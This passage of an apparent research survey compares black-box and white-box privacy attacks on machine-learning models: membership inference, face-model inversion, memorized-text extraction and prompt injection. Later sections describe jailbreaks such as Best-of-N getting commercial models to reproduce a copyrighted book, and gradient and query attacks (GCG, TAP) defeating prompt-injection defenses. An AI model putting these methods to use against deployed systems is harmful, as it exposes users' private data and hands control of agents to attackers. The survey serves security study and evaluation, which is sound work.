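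LiRA queries the target with 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image. That takes about a third of a second on a phone at 20 milliseconds per query, or costs about two cents on a server that charges a dollar per thousand queries. Nearly all the computation goes into training the reference models, which the attacker does on their own computers. An "offline" version needs less computation because it uses only reference models that weren't trained on the record, but it identifies fewer training records. LiRA remains the main benchmark for newer attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

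### The argument that weights add nothing

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the best possible attack needs only the target's loss on the record. They assume that training produces a set of weights θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−total training loss of θ / T)

where T, the temperature, describes how random the training is. Weights with a lower loss are more likely, and any two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely.

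The total loss is a sum over the training records. Adding one record therefore multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−ℓ / T), where ℓ is the loss of θ on that record, and by a constant that is the same for every θ. To compare "trained with the record" and "trained without it," the attacker needs to know nothing about θ except ℓ. If the other training records are fixed, the probability of membership is

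σ( (τ − ℓ) / T + ln(π / (1 − π)) )

- τ is the typical loss on the record among models that didn't train on it.
- π is the share of candidates that are members.
- σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns the result into a probability.

With T = 1, τ = 2 and ℓ = 0.5, the record has an 82% chance of being a member if half the candidates are members, but only a 4% chance if one in 100 is. The attacker can get ℓ from a single score and estimate τ with reference models, much as LiRA does.

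The black-box attacker in this argument sees the score of the correct class, so the result doesn't apply to an app that returns only labels.

### Why the training method matters

Developers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly calculates the gradient on a small random batch of records and moves the weights a step to lower the loss. Suri and colleagues object that the exponential formula describes a different procedure, in which the steps shrink toward zero and the developer adds carefully chosen noise. With ordinary SGD, the weights keep moving around a minimum of the loss. How far they move in each direction depends on the shape of the loss around that minimum, so two sets of weights with the same total loss aren't equally likely.

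They derive a different score for the best attack:

score = ℓ / (1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄) / λ

- μ is the momentum, which sets how much of each step carries over into the next, and λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.
- I₁ measures how far the record shifts the weights.
- I₂ measures how closely that shift lines up with the combined influence of the other training records.
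- I₃ and I₄ are small corrections for a penalty on large weights.

The attacker finds the shift by multiplying the record's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how the gradient changes as each weight changes. Suppose a model has two weights whose entries in the Hessian are 100 and 1, meaning the loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first as along the second. If the record's gradient is 1 for both, the record shifts the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 1. These gradients are taken with respect to the weights, so the attacker needs the weights to calculate them.

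The shift terms account for most of the attack's success. On a smaller version of one dataset, I₁ alone found 0.09% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, and I₂ alone found 0.70%. Together they found 16.65%, and adding the loss raised this to 19.00%.

The new derivation assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near the minimum and isn't zero there, that training has settled into a steady pattern, and that removing one record changes neither the Hessian nor the minimum loss. Large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly come close to violating the nonzero-loss assumption. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much the weights add, so Suri and colleagues tested the score on three small models.

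| Data | LiRA, 1% false positives | Weights, 1% false positives | LiRA, 0.1% false positives | Weights, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 4.70% | 13.69% | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd (odd or even digits) | 2.77% | 2.61% | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.98% | 4.06% | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The white-box attack finds about three times as many members as LiRA on Purchase-100 at a 1% false positive rate, but slightly fewer on MNIST-Odd. The MNIST-Odd result is surprising because Suri and colleagues chose a simple model and squared-error loss for it to fit the theory's assumption about a quadratic loss.

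### How many flagged records are really members

The share of flagged records that are members, called precision, depends on how common members are among the candidates:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this formula to the Purchase-100 results.

| Attack | False positive rate | Precision if half are members | Precision if one in 100 is a member |
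|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 1% | 82% | 5% |
| Weights | 1% | 93% | 12% |
| LiRA | 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| Weights | 0.1% | 99% | 43% |

If 100 of 10,000 candidate records are members of the training set, the white-box attacker flags about 14 members and 99 non-members at a 1% false-positive rate. LiRA flags about five members and also 99 non-members. Both attacks look reliable when half the candidates are members, but when members are rare, most of the records they flag were never in the data. Having the weights helps more at the stricter rate, although more than half of the flagged records are still non-members.

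### An attacker who knows everyone else's records

The white-box attack uses every other training record to calculate I₂, but someone who extracts a model from an app gets the weights and not these records. Suri and colleagues say they aren't proposing a better attack for adversaries. They measured how quickly the white-box attack's advantage disappears on the smaller version of Purchase-100. On that dataset, LiRA found 9.56% of members at a 1% false positive rate and 2.79% at 0.1%.

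| Share of the other records known | Members found, 1% false positives | Members found, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.09% | 19.09% |
| 90% | 13.53% | 4.17% |
| 80% | 6.47% | 1.59% |
| 60% | 3.38% | 0.86% |
| 20% | 0.85% | 0.11% |

The attack still beats LiRA with 90% of the other records, but it does worse than LiRA with 80% and no better than guessing with 20%.

The attack's success could therefore come from knowing the other records rather than from having the weights. To test this, Suri and colleagues ran a leave-one-out control, in which a black-box attacker also knows every other record and, for each candidate, trains 100 reference models on them. They compared the attacks by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. The white-box attack reached 0.791 and the control reached 0.737. They conclude that the weights are the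 main source of the advantage.

The control is limited evidence because it clearly didn't make the best use of its extra information. Ordinary LiRA scored 0.767 without knowing the other records. At higher false positive rates, the control also did about as well as the white-box attack. It found 23.4% of members at a false positive rate of about 5%, compared with 23.0% for the white-box attack, and 66.8% at a rate of about 30%, compared with 64.0%. The weights may still help a lot at very low false positive rates, but showing this would require a comparison with a stronger black-box attack that knows the same records.

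The white-box attack is also sensitive to its settings. On a four-layer network, it found only 1.14% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while LiRA found 25.17%. After Suri and colleagues changed the damping, a constant that makes the Hessian easier to invert, the attack found 13.11%, still well below LiRA. At a 0.1% false positive rate, however, the adjusted attack found 12.12% of members and LiRA found 9.09%. Suri and colleagues don't know how to choose the damping in advance.

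### Weights in place of training details

Having the weights can also make up for not knowing how the developer trained the model. LiRA works best when its reference models closely imitate the target, which requires similar data and training settings. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) presents a white-box attack that needs no reference models. It relies on a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, a trained network's weights approach a weighted sum of gradients from its training records. The attacker calculates a gradient for each candidate record and finds the combination that best reproduces the weights.

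Suppose a network has weights (2, 3, 5) and three candidate records have gradients (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The only combination of gradients that gives the weights is twice the first plus three times the second plus zero times the third, so the first two records are probably in the training data. For a real network, the solution is only approximate, and training records that the model classifies easily can also get a coefficient near zero, so the attack misses many of them.

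The table shows the share of members found at a 0.01% false positive rate on CINIC-10, a collection of images in ten classes.

| What the attacker doesn't know | LiRA (scores) | ImpMIA (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| The training settings | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| Which candidates come from a different source | 3.73% | 3.28% |
| The share of candidates that are members | 5.70% | 5.19% |
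| All three | 2.27% | 5.32% |

LiRA finds more members than ImpMIA unless all three pieces of information are missing. LiRA's reference models used one fixed set of wrong values for the unknown settings, such as a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. A real attacker could try several sets and keep those whose models behave most like the target, so the last row may overstate how much the weights help. ImpMIA also works best when the candidates include the whole training set, for example when someone suspects that a developer trained on part of a public dataset. An attacker with the weights can run either attack.

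*LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) presents another white-box attack, which starts with random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same activations inside the network as the candidate image. The attack then passes the result to GLiR, an existing attack that checks whether an input's gradient looks like a training record's. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% false positive rate, LeakBoost found 20.15% of members in AlexNet, an older image classifier, and 11.80% in a small vision transformer. The best earlier white-box attacks tested found 1.28% and 1.01%. On ResNet-18, however, LeakBoost found 0.95%, which is no better than guessing.

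Kravchik Taub and colleagues didn't compare LeakBoost with LiRA. The attacks LeakBoost beat were close to chance, so the improvement doesn't show that weights reveal more than scores. LeakBoost identified 0.08% of members of a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 training set at a 0.1% false positive rate. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA identified 10.27% at the same rate on another ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two models were trained differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. LeakBoost's designers also tuned it on 2,000 known members of each target's training set, which a thief would rarely have.

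### Well-trained models reveal less

Membership attacks work best on models that have overfitted, meaning they do much better on their training data than on new data. Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA on CIFAR-10 models trained with standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as varying the training images and randomly switching off neurons. They also tested it on models that started from a public ImageNet model. The precision columns use a target of one false positive in 100,000, and the attacker sets the threshold using only reference models.

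| Training | Test accuracy | Members found, 0.1% false positives | Precision, half are members | Precision, one in 10 | Precision, one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA setup | 93.63% | 10.27% | 99.94% | 99.46% | 94.73% |
| Less overfitting | 94.09% | 2.72% | 98.42% | 90.93% | 66.52% |
| Less overfitting, public model | 97.00% | 0.52% | 91.49% | 70.75% | 49.13% |

Better training made the model more accurate and cut the share of training records that the attack identified to one-twentieth. This matters for phones because many phone apps adapt public models.

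Part of the drop in precision comes from the threshold. Many studies, including the one by Suri and colleagues, set it using the target's scores on known non-members. An attacker who relies on reference models instead can miss the intended false positive rate by a lot. When one record in 100 was a member, precision varied by 35 to 45 percentage points between targets in the last two rows. An attacker could avoid some of this error by setting the threshold with records created after training ended, since those can't be members.

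Jebreel and Sánchez also trained models 12 times, changing only the random seed. LiRA flagged 4,833 different training images in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. This inconsistency is a problem for a developer who wants to find and protect the most exposed records, but it matters less to an attacker, who targets one particular model.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) checked 13 black-box attacks against four conditions. The target model should not overfit badly, its accuracy should be close to the best available, at least 95% of the records the attack flags should be members when one in ten candidates is a member, and the attack should not require too much computation. None of the attacks met all four conditions. Of the 37 tests whose published figures allowed a check for overfitting,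 27 used overfitted models.

The condition on computation is too strict for small models, since it treats any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding. In Suri and colleagues' tests, training all of LiRA's reference models for Purchase-100 took a little over three hours. Attacks with a precision below 95% can also do harm. If an attack raises the probability that someone was in an addiction study from 1% to 49%, an insurer might act on it. Jebreel and colleagues accept that such results can provide leads for further investigation, but argue that people can still deny having taken part. They didn't review any white-box attacks, so their conclusion doesn't establish how much access to the weights helps an attacker.

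### Scores that an app hides

When a model is in an app, the benefit of having its weights is easy to confuse with the benefit of seeing its scores. The roughly 20 Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked returned only labels, so a user can't run LiRA through the app. Someone who extracts the model can run it directly, read its scores and use LiRA. The file helps this attacker a great deal, but a server that returned scores would have given them the same information.

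The size of that gain depends on how good label-only attacks are. The simplest one, described in the previous section, guesses "member" whenever the model is right. The overfitted CIFAR-10 model in the table above was right on 99.94% of training images and 93.63% of new ones. If one candidate in ten is a member, only 10.6% of the records this attacker flags are members, compared with 10% for picking at random. LiRA's precision is 99.46%, but at that setting it finds only 4% of members.

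A better label-only attack measures how much the attacker has to change a record before the model labels it differently, because training records are often farther from the decision boundary than other records. HopSkipJump can estimate that distance, typically in about 35 seconds per photo on a sealed phone. But when Kravchik Taub and colleagues measured the distance with access to the weights, the attack identified only 0.95–1.51% of members at a 1% false positive rate. An attacker who can only estimate the distance from labels is unlikely to do better with that method. Comparing a record's distance with its distances in reference models, as LiRA does with scores, could work better.

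Many commercial language-model services also withhold the scores these attacks need, according to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026). Sealing a phone blocks LiRA if the phone returns only labels, but not if it still returns precise scores. The membership results for shielded models in the previous section compared attackers who had the weights with attackers who saw only labels, so the difference between them includes the benefit of seeing scores.

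Like NIST, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) counts the training data as part of white-box access, but it notes that someone who has all the data doesn't need to infer membership.

### Privacy audits with and without the weights

Differential privacy limits how well any membership attack can work. The developer adds noise during training so that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of e^ε. Sablayrolles and colleagues show that membership inference can raise an attacker's confidence by at most ε/4. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 52.5% sure.

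The guarantee covers an attacker who has the weights and knows every other training record, so it still holds if the developer ships the model in a readable file. Providing it lowers the model's accuracy and takes more computation during training.

An auditor can test such a guarantee by attacking the model. If the guarantee holds, the attack's true positive rate (TPR) can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate (FPR), so ε must be at least ln(TPR / FPR). The table applies this bound to Suri and colleagues' results at a 0.1% false positive rate.

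| Data | Minimum ε from scores (LiRA) | Minimum ε from weights and all other records |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 2.28 | 4.32 |
| MNIST-Odd | 1.84 | 1.63 |
| FashionMNIST | 1.84 | 2.19 |

These are rough estimates for models trained without differential privacy, and a formal audit would lower them to allow for sampling error. They still show how access can change the result. If the developer of the Purchase-100 model claimed an ε of 3, an auditor with the weights and the training data would find that the results contradicted the claim, but an auditor using LiRA would not.

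Most thieves can't use the white-box method because they lack the training records it requires, but a developer's own auditor has all of them. The method also doesn't require the developer to hold back data for training reference models. On Purchase-100, it could check 1,000 records in about 46 minutes, compared with more than three hours for LiRA.

The method doesn't yet scale to ordinary phone models. The Purchase-100 network has about 22,500 parameters, and its Hessian takes up about 4 gigabytes. For MobileNetV2, with 3.4 million parameters, the Hessian would take up about 92 terabytes. An approximation avoids storing the Hessian and finds almost as many members as the full method, but it took 85 seconds per record even on the small network.

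## Reconstructing training data

In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover a training record, or a likeness of it, from the model. The attacker doesn't need to have the record already, as they would for membership inference. Researchers have mostly attacked face classifiers, which name the person in a photo, and language models, which can repeat passages of their training text.

The attack on classifiers is called model inversion. The attacker picks one of the people the classifier can recognize, then looks for an image that gets a high score for that person. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues did this by adjusting the image's pixels directly. Some of their experiments took 50 to 80 days when they had to estimate gradients from queries, according to *Unstoppable Attack* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). On modern networks, adjusting pixels produces images that score highly but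 don't look like faces.

### Searching for a face instead of pixels

Newer attacks use a generator, a model that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic face. The attacker trains one on public photos, or downloads one, and searches for the numbers that produce the right face. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the usual method, which looks for the z that minimizes

−ln p(G(z)) + γ × R(z)

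- z is the list of numbers, and G(z) is the face the generator makes from it.
- p is the target's score for the chosen person.
- R(z) is a penalty for unrealistic faces, and γ sets how much it counts.

An attacker with the weights gets the gradient for every number in z from one backward pass through the target and the generator. An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient with two queries per number. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses generators that take 512 numbers, so estimating the full gradient takes 1,024 queries, or about 20 seconds on a phone. Estimating it for a photo's color values would take 301,056 queries. The generator therefore removes most of the disadvantage of not having the weights.

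### Using scores or labels

Measuring full gradients is still slow, and most score-based attacks search in other ways. Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, present RLB-MI, which trains a small network (the agent) to propose values of z. The attacker makes each face, queries the target with it and gives the agent a reward. With the paper's settings, the reward is

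4 ln p + 8 ln(p − q)

where q is the highest score for anyone else. (If q is at least as high as p, a tiny positive number replaces the difference.) A face that scores 40% for the chosen person and 25% for someone else earns −18.8. A face that scores 60% and 10% earns −7.6, so the agent learns to make proposals more like the second.

The attack takes 40,000 rounds per person, or about 13 minutes on a sealed phone. Li and colleagues count 80,000 queries because the general version of the algorithm tests two faces per round, but with Han and colleagues' settings, both faces are the same.

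An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing useful until a face gets the chosen person's label. BREP-MI, from 2022, generates random faces until one does. It then queries faces at a fixed distance around that one in the generator's space and moves away from those that get a different label. Once all of them get the right label, it increases the distance and repeats. Unlike HopSkipJump, which follows the decision boundary, BREP-MI moves away from it, because faces far inside the region with the person's label usually look more like the person. Han and colleagues point out that no one can predict how many random faces the first step will take, and for some people it may never succeed.

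In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) instead train a surrogate on the target's labels and run a white-box attack on the surrogate. Labeling public photos isn't enough, because some people in the private data don't resemble anyone in the public data. When Li and colleagues had one target classify 20,000 generated faces, it assigned none to 65.9% of the 8,631 people it could recognize. A surrogate trained on labeled public photos gave an attack accuracy of only 5.87%.

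Nguyen and colleagues' attack, LOKT, trains the generator and the surrogate together. The generator makes a face meant to get a particular person's label, the target labels it, and the surrogate learns from the target's label. LOKT then uses the surrogate's gradients to train the generator to make faces that get the intended label. This raised accuracy from 5.87% to 42.07% with the same white-box attack. Training three larger surrogates on 500,000 of the generated faces raised it to 69.00%.

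### Weights, scores and labels on the same targets

The table compares attacks on the same target at different levels of access. It includes PPO-MI (Shou, 2025), another attack based on reinforcement learning. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, usually trained on the same private photos, assigns to the right person.

The first three columns of results are for classifiers with the same architecture and 64-by-64-pixel inputs, trained on photos of 1,000 people from CelebA, a celebrity photo collection. Shou doesn't clearly state which data this comparison used, but the results closely match Han and colleagues' results on CelebA. Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that takes larger photos and recognizes 8,631 people.

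| Attack | Attacker uses | Han and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Shou | Li and colleagues | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Weights | 25.4% | 26.2% | 25.5% | – | Run locally |
| KED-MI | Weights | 74.1% | 81.1% | 70.1% | – | Run locally |
| PLG-MI | Weights | – | 99.0% | – | – | Run locally |
| MIRROR | Weights | – | – | – | 63.3% | Run locally |
| PPA | Weights | – | – | – | 100% | Run locally |
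| MIRROR | Scores | 53.0% | – | 52.5% | 24.5% | 120,000 for one person |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 79.3% | – | 77.4% | 42.9% | 40,000–80,000 per person |
| PPO-MI | Scores | – | – | 79.7% | – | 20,000 |
| SMILE | Scores | – | – | – | 44.2% | 3,500 for one person |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 72.1% | 73.9% | – | – | 18.0 million in total |
| LOKT | Labels | – | 93.9% | – | – | 12.7 million in total |

BREP-MI uses only the model's predicted labels but does almost three times as well as GMI, a white-box attack from 2020. Han and colleagues used the same generator for both, so the difference comes from the way BREP-MI searches. An attacker with the weights could run the same search on their own copy of the model.

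LOKT also beats KED-MI, a white-box attack from 2021, but it does so by running a newer white-box attack, PLG-MI, on its surrogates. PLG-MI's generator can make a face for a chosen person, which narrows the search. In all nine combinations of target and public photos that Nguyen and colleagues report, LOKT beat KED-MI but lost to PLG-MI with the real weights, by 5 to 35 points. Better methods have therefore let label-only attacks overtake older white-box attacks, but the weights still help when the method is the same.

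The gap was largest on FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity photos, when the attacker's public photos came from a different source. In that test, PLG-MI reached 89.1% and LOKT reached 53.7%.

Li and colleagues ran MIRROR both with and without the weights, which gives another fairly direct comparison. Its accuracy was 24.5% without them and 63.3% with them. Each test apparently covered only 49 people, so one person changes a result by two points, but the difference is too large to be explained by which people were tested.

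The score-based attackers in Li and colleagues' tests stopped long before they ran out of useful queries. PPA takes about 14,000 gradient steps per person. The owner of a sealed phone that returns precise scores could measure all of those gradients with about 14.3 million queries, which would take a little over three days. On a server that charges a dollar per thousand queries, those queries would cost about $14,300 per person. *DiffMI* (2025), which attacks face recognition using a diffusion model as the generator, also found that a good query attack came close to the white-box version but needed more queries.

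LOKT's 12.7 million queries would take about three days on a phone, but the attacker makes them only once. Nguyen and colleagues then attacked 300 people, an average of about 42,000 queries per person, and attacking the other 700 would need no new queries for the surrogates. Li and colleagues' attack, SMILE, also starts with a surrogate and then refines each face by querying the target. For 50 people, SMILE needs 52,500 queries, which take 18 minutes on a phone or cost about $53 on a server, while RLB-MI would need two to four million queries.

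PPO-MI's low query count is doubtful. Shou's comparison table gives 20,000 queries, but the text describes 40,000 episodes, and the algorithm queries the target twice at every step. That would take at least 80,000 queries. The paper also gives KED-MI's accuracy on CelebA as 72.4% in one place and 82.4% in another.

Defenses against inversion seem to hurt query attacks more than white-box ones. Li and colleagues tested a target trained with BiDO, a defense meant to make a model's internal values depend less on the details of its inputs. The white-box attack PPA still succeeded 93.9% of the time, compared with 22.4% for SMILE and 8.2% for RLB-MI, which use only queries. But LOKT, which used 12.7 million label queries, succeeded 60.7% of the time against a different BiDO model, compared with 87.5% for the white-box attack PLG-MI. So a small query budget may explain much of the gap that Li and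 colleagues found.

### Quantized models

Models on phones often use 8-bit whole numbers, which block the usual white-box attack. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, ran PLG-MI on two 8-bit palmprint classifiers. One returned a gradient of zero, and the other had no way to calculate a gradient.

Query attacks still worked. The table shows the share of 50 people whose palmprints were reconstructed well enough that both the target model and an independent classifier recognized them.

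| Precision | Target's accuracy | RLB-MI (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.01% | 54% | 20% |
| 8-bit | 98.03% | 40% | 30% |
| 6-bit | 98.03% | 28% | 18% |
| 4-bit | 60.10% | 32% | 20% |

With 50 people, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. On a face classifier, reducing the precision to 4 bits lowered RLB-MI's success only from 57.9% to 53.6%. Quantization is therefore weak protection. An attacker with the file gets only unlimited queries until they restore the gradients, which they can probably do with a conversion tool such as REOM.

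### A match is not a recovered photo

The accuracy figures above depend on a second classifier, which can match an image to a person even when the image doesn't look like them. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* by using Gemini 2.0, a model that can compare images, to judge whether each reconstructed face showed the same person as four real photos. When tested on pairs of real photos, Gemini labeled 93.84% of the pairs showing the same person as matches, along with 4.41% of the pairs showing different people.

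| White-box attack | Target and private data | Accuracy by second classifier | Accuracy by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| KED-MI | VGG16, CelebA | 73.1% | 69.5% |
| PLG-MI | VGG16, CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |

Across 27 setups, no attack reached an 80% success rate when Gemini judged the reconstructions. Ho and colleagues explain why a second classifier accepts images that Gemini rejects by comparing these false matches to adversarial examples. The attacker changes an image until the target's score rises, and some of those changes also fool other classifiers trained on the same photos. In one test, the second classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected, but less than 1% of ordinary photos of the wrong people.

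This weakens the comparison between attacks as well as the individual figures. PLG-MI leads KED-MI by 26 points when scored by the second classifier but by only four when scored by Gemini. LOKT relies on PLG-MI, so its lead over KED-MI may shrink in the same way. Query attacks have the same problem. Li and colleagues found that some of RLB-MI's highest-scoring faces were badly distorted.

An attack can produce a good likeness without recovering a training photo. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, trained a classifier on photos with shuffled names. It got 99.6% of them right, which it could do only by memorizing them, yet inversion failed to recover the faces. They also trained models on photos with more than 97% of the pixels deleted, and inversion worked about as well as it did with intact photos. The attack recovers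 what the model learned about telling people apart, and the generator fills in the rest from public faces. A likeness can still do harm, for example by showing what an anonymous patient looks like.

Torp and colleagues also found that several inversion defenses made models easier to fool with adversarial examples, in close proportion to the protection they gave. If the reverse is also true, adversarial training may make it easier to reconstruct the faces that a phone's classifier was trained on.

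### Memorized text in language models

Language models can repeat training text word for word, so anyone who has the original can check whether an attack worked. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) attacked four commercial models in two phases. The researchers first gave each model a short phrase from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more in the second phase.

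Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with requests to reproduce book text without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which tries many altered versions of a request until the model complies with one. For the first Harry Potter book, the attack recovered about 96% of the text nearly word for word from Claude, 77% from Gemini, 70% from Grok and 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

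Researchers with an open-weight model can measure memorization without generating any text. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing this for 42% of the first Harry Potter book.

With **token probabilities**, one run of the model is enough to calculate how likely it is to produce a given passage. Someone who sees only the generated text has to estimate this by sampling. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, the model produces the passage 61% of the time. At 90% each, it does so about once in 194 attempts. But the calculation requires the passage itself, so it helps an author or an auditor more than a thief. A thief without the passage can only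 treat unusually high probabilities as a hint that the model is repeating training data.

**Unlimited sampling** matters mainly for weakly memorized text. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 194 attempts at a 50-token passage cost about ten cents. If the model gives each token a probability of 80%, it produces the passage about once in 70,000 attempts, which would cost $35. Recovering a 100,000-token book at that rate would cost about $70,000, and the service could easily notice so many repeated requests. Someone with the weights would pay only for computing. With or without the weights, an attacker would still need a way to recognize the right version among tens of thousands of wrong ones.

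**Output filters and refusals** made the most visible difference in the commercial test, although a jailbreak extracted nearly all of the book from Claude. A service can block copyrighted passages with a filter that runs outside the model, but someone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Refusals learned in training remain in the weights.

The two studies tested different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much more text an attacker could extract with the weights than with queries alone. GPT-4.1 may have memorized little of the book, or most of it but refused to reproduce the text. Someone with its weights could find out by calculating the probability the model assigns to each passage.

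## Language models and the power to change the weights

An attacker who has a language model's weights can use them to find inputs that make the model misbehave, or can change the weights so that the model behaves differently on every input. An attacker who can only query the model can often find bad inputs too, but cannot change the weights.

Attacks through inputs come in two kinds. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's. As with a spam filter, an attacker can develop the text on their own phone before sending it.

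### A gradient points between words

An attacker can follow the gradient in an image by changing each color value one or two levels at a time. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and only the lists that belong to real tokens can appear in a message.

Suppose each token had just one number, x, and the loss, which the attacker now wants to lower, were (x − 3)². The current token is at 2, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. Moving to 2.1 would lower the loss to 0.81, but there is no token at 2.1. If the next token up is at 5, extrapolating from the gradient gives a loss of −5 there, but the true loss is 4. The attacker therefore can't use the gradient to choose a replacement token, even though it is correct at 2.

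The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens, then runs the model to see which ones help. The original version took 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 runs of the model, to choose 20 tokens. By comparison, PGD fooled an ordinary image classifier in seven steps on average. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommends attacks that work directly on text.

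### Gradient attacks against query attacks

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares GCG with TAP, a query attack in which a second language model writes and revises the injected text. The comparison uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model handles simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tests more query attacks on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. These include the paper's own attack, AutoInject, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning and makes at most 260 queries per task. The table combines results from both papers, with the GCG and TAP figures taken from Hofer et al.

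| Attack on Qwen3-4B | Attacker uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no search | Nothing | 11.2% |
| GCG | Weights | 23.0% |
| Random changes, keeping the best | Queries | 30.0% |
| TAP, written by GPT-5-mini | Queries | 36.6% |
| Evolutionary search | Queries | 40.0% |
| AutoInject | Queries | 42.5% |
| TAP, written by GPT-5 | Queries | 44.6% |

With only 80 tasks, the differences among the last four attacks could be due to chance, but GCG clearly did worse than them. It was also slower, with one run taking about 1.5 hours on a data-center GPU, compared with 0.6 hours for TAP.

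Someone who has the weights can run TAP too, so this doesn't mean that having them is a disadvantage. TAP also had help from a much more capable model than the one it was attacking, while GCG had none. When the attackers had to find one injection that worked across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time with help from GPT-5 and 10.7% with help from GPT-5-mini, compared with 24.1% for GCG.

Hofer and colleagues ran a better test of what the gradient adds by choosing GCG's candidate tokens at random and leaving everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%, so the gradient gave no measurable help. But both versions picked the best candidate using the loss, which someone who sees only the model's written answers can't calculate.

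### Attacks on defended models

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses with gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human volunteers, and most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. They tried gradients on only one defense, a protective prompt called RPO. Against RPO, the gradient attack, GCG, succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack was guided partly by token probabilities, so these results don't compare access to the weights with access to text alone.

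The human volunteers did better than the search attack. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one volunteer succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries. The volunteers had an advantage over a single run of a program because there were hundreds of them, but the best individual who tried all 29 still succeeded on 75%.

Resisting GCG is weak evidence that a defense works. *PIArena* (2026) found that DataSentinel, which tests incoming text for hidden instructions, was highly robust against GCG, but Nasr and colleagues had already bypassed DataSentinel with reinforcement learning in every case they tried.

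The best evidence that weights still help comes from better gradient attacks. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve on more than 30 existing white-box methods and tested the resulting attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best new method succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier one. Many of the older methods' failures therefore came from poor algorithms, and gradients may be more useful on text than the comparisons with TAP suggest.

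Query attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B have produced very different results. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time, and successful attacks took a median of 37 queries. Chen and colleagues succeeded only 21.88% of the time, but they chose the hardest AgentDojo tasks and stopped at 260 queries. Panfilov and colleagues set an easier goal, making the model output one particular word, but allowed each attack enough computing for the model to read about seven million tokens. *Fair ASR* (2026) describes the same problem in jailbreak research, where differences in query limits and in the use of helper models make it hard to tell an efficient attack from one that used more resources.

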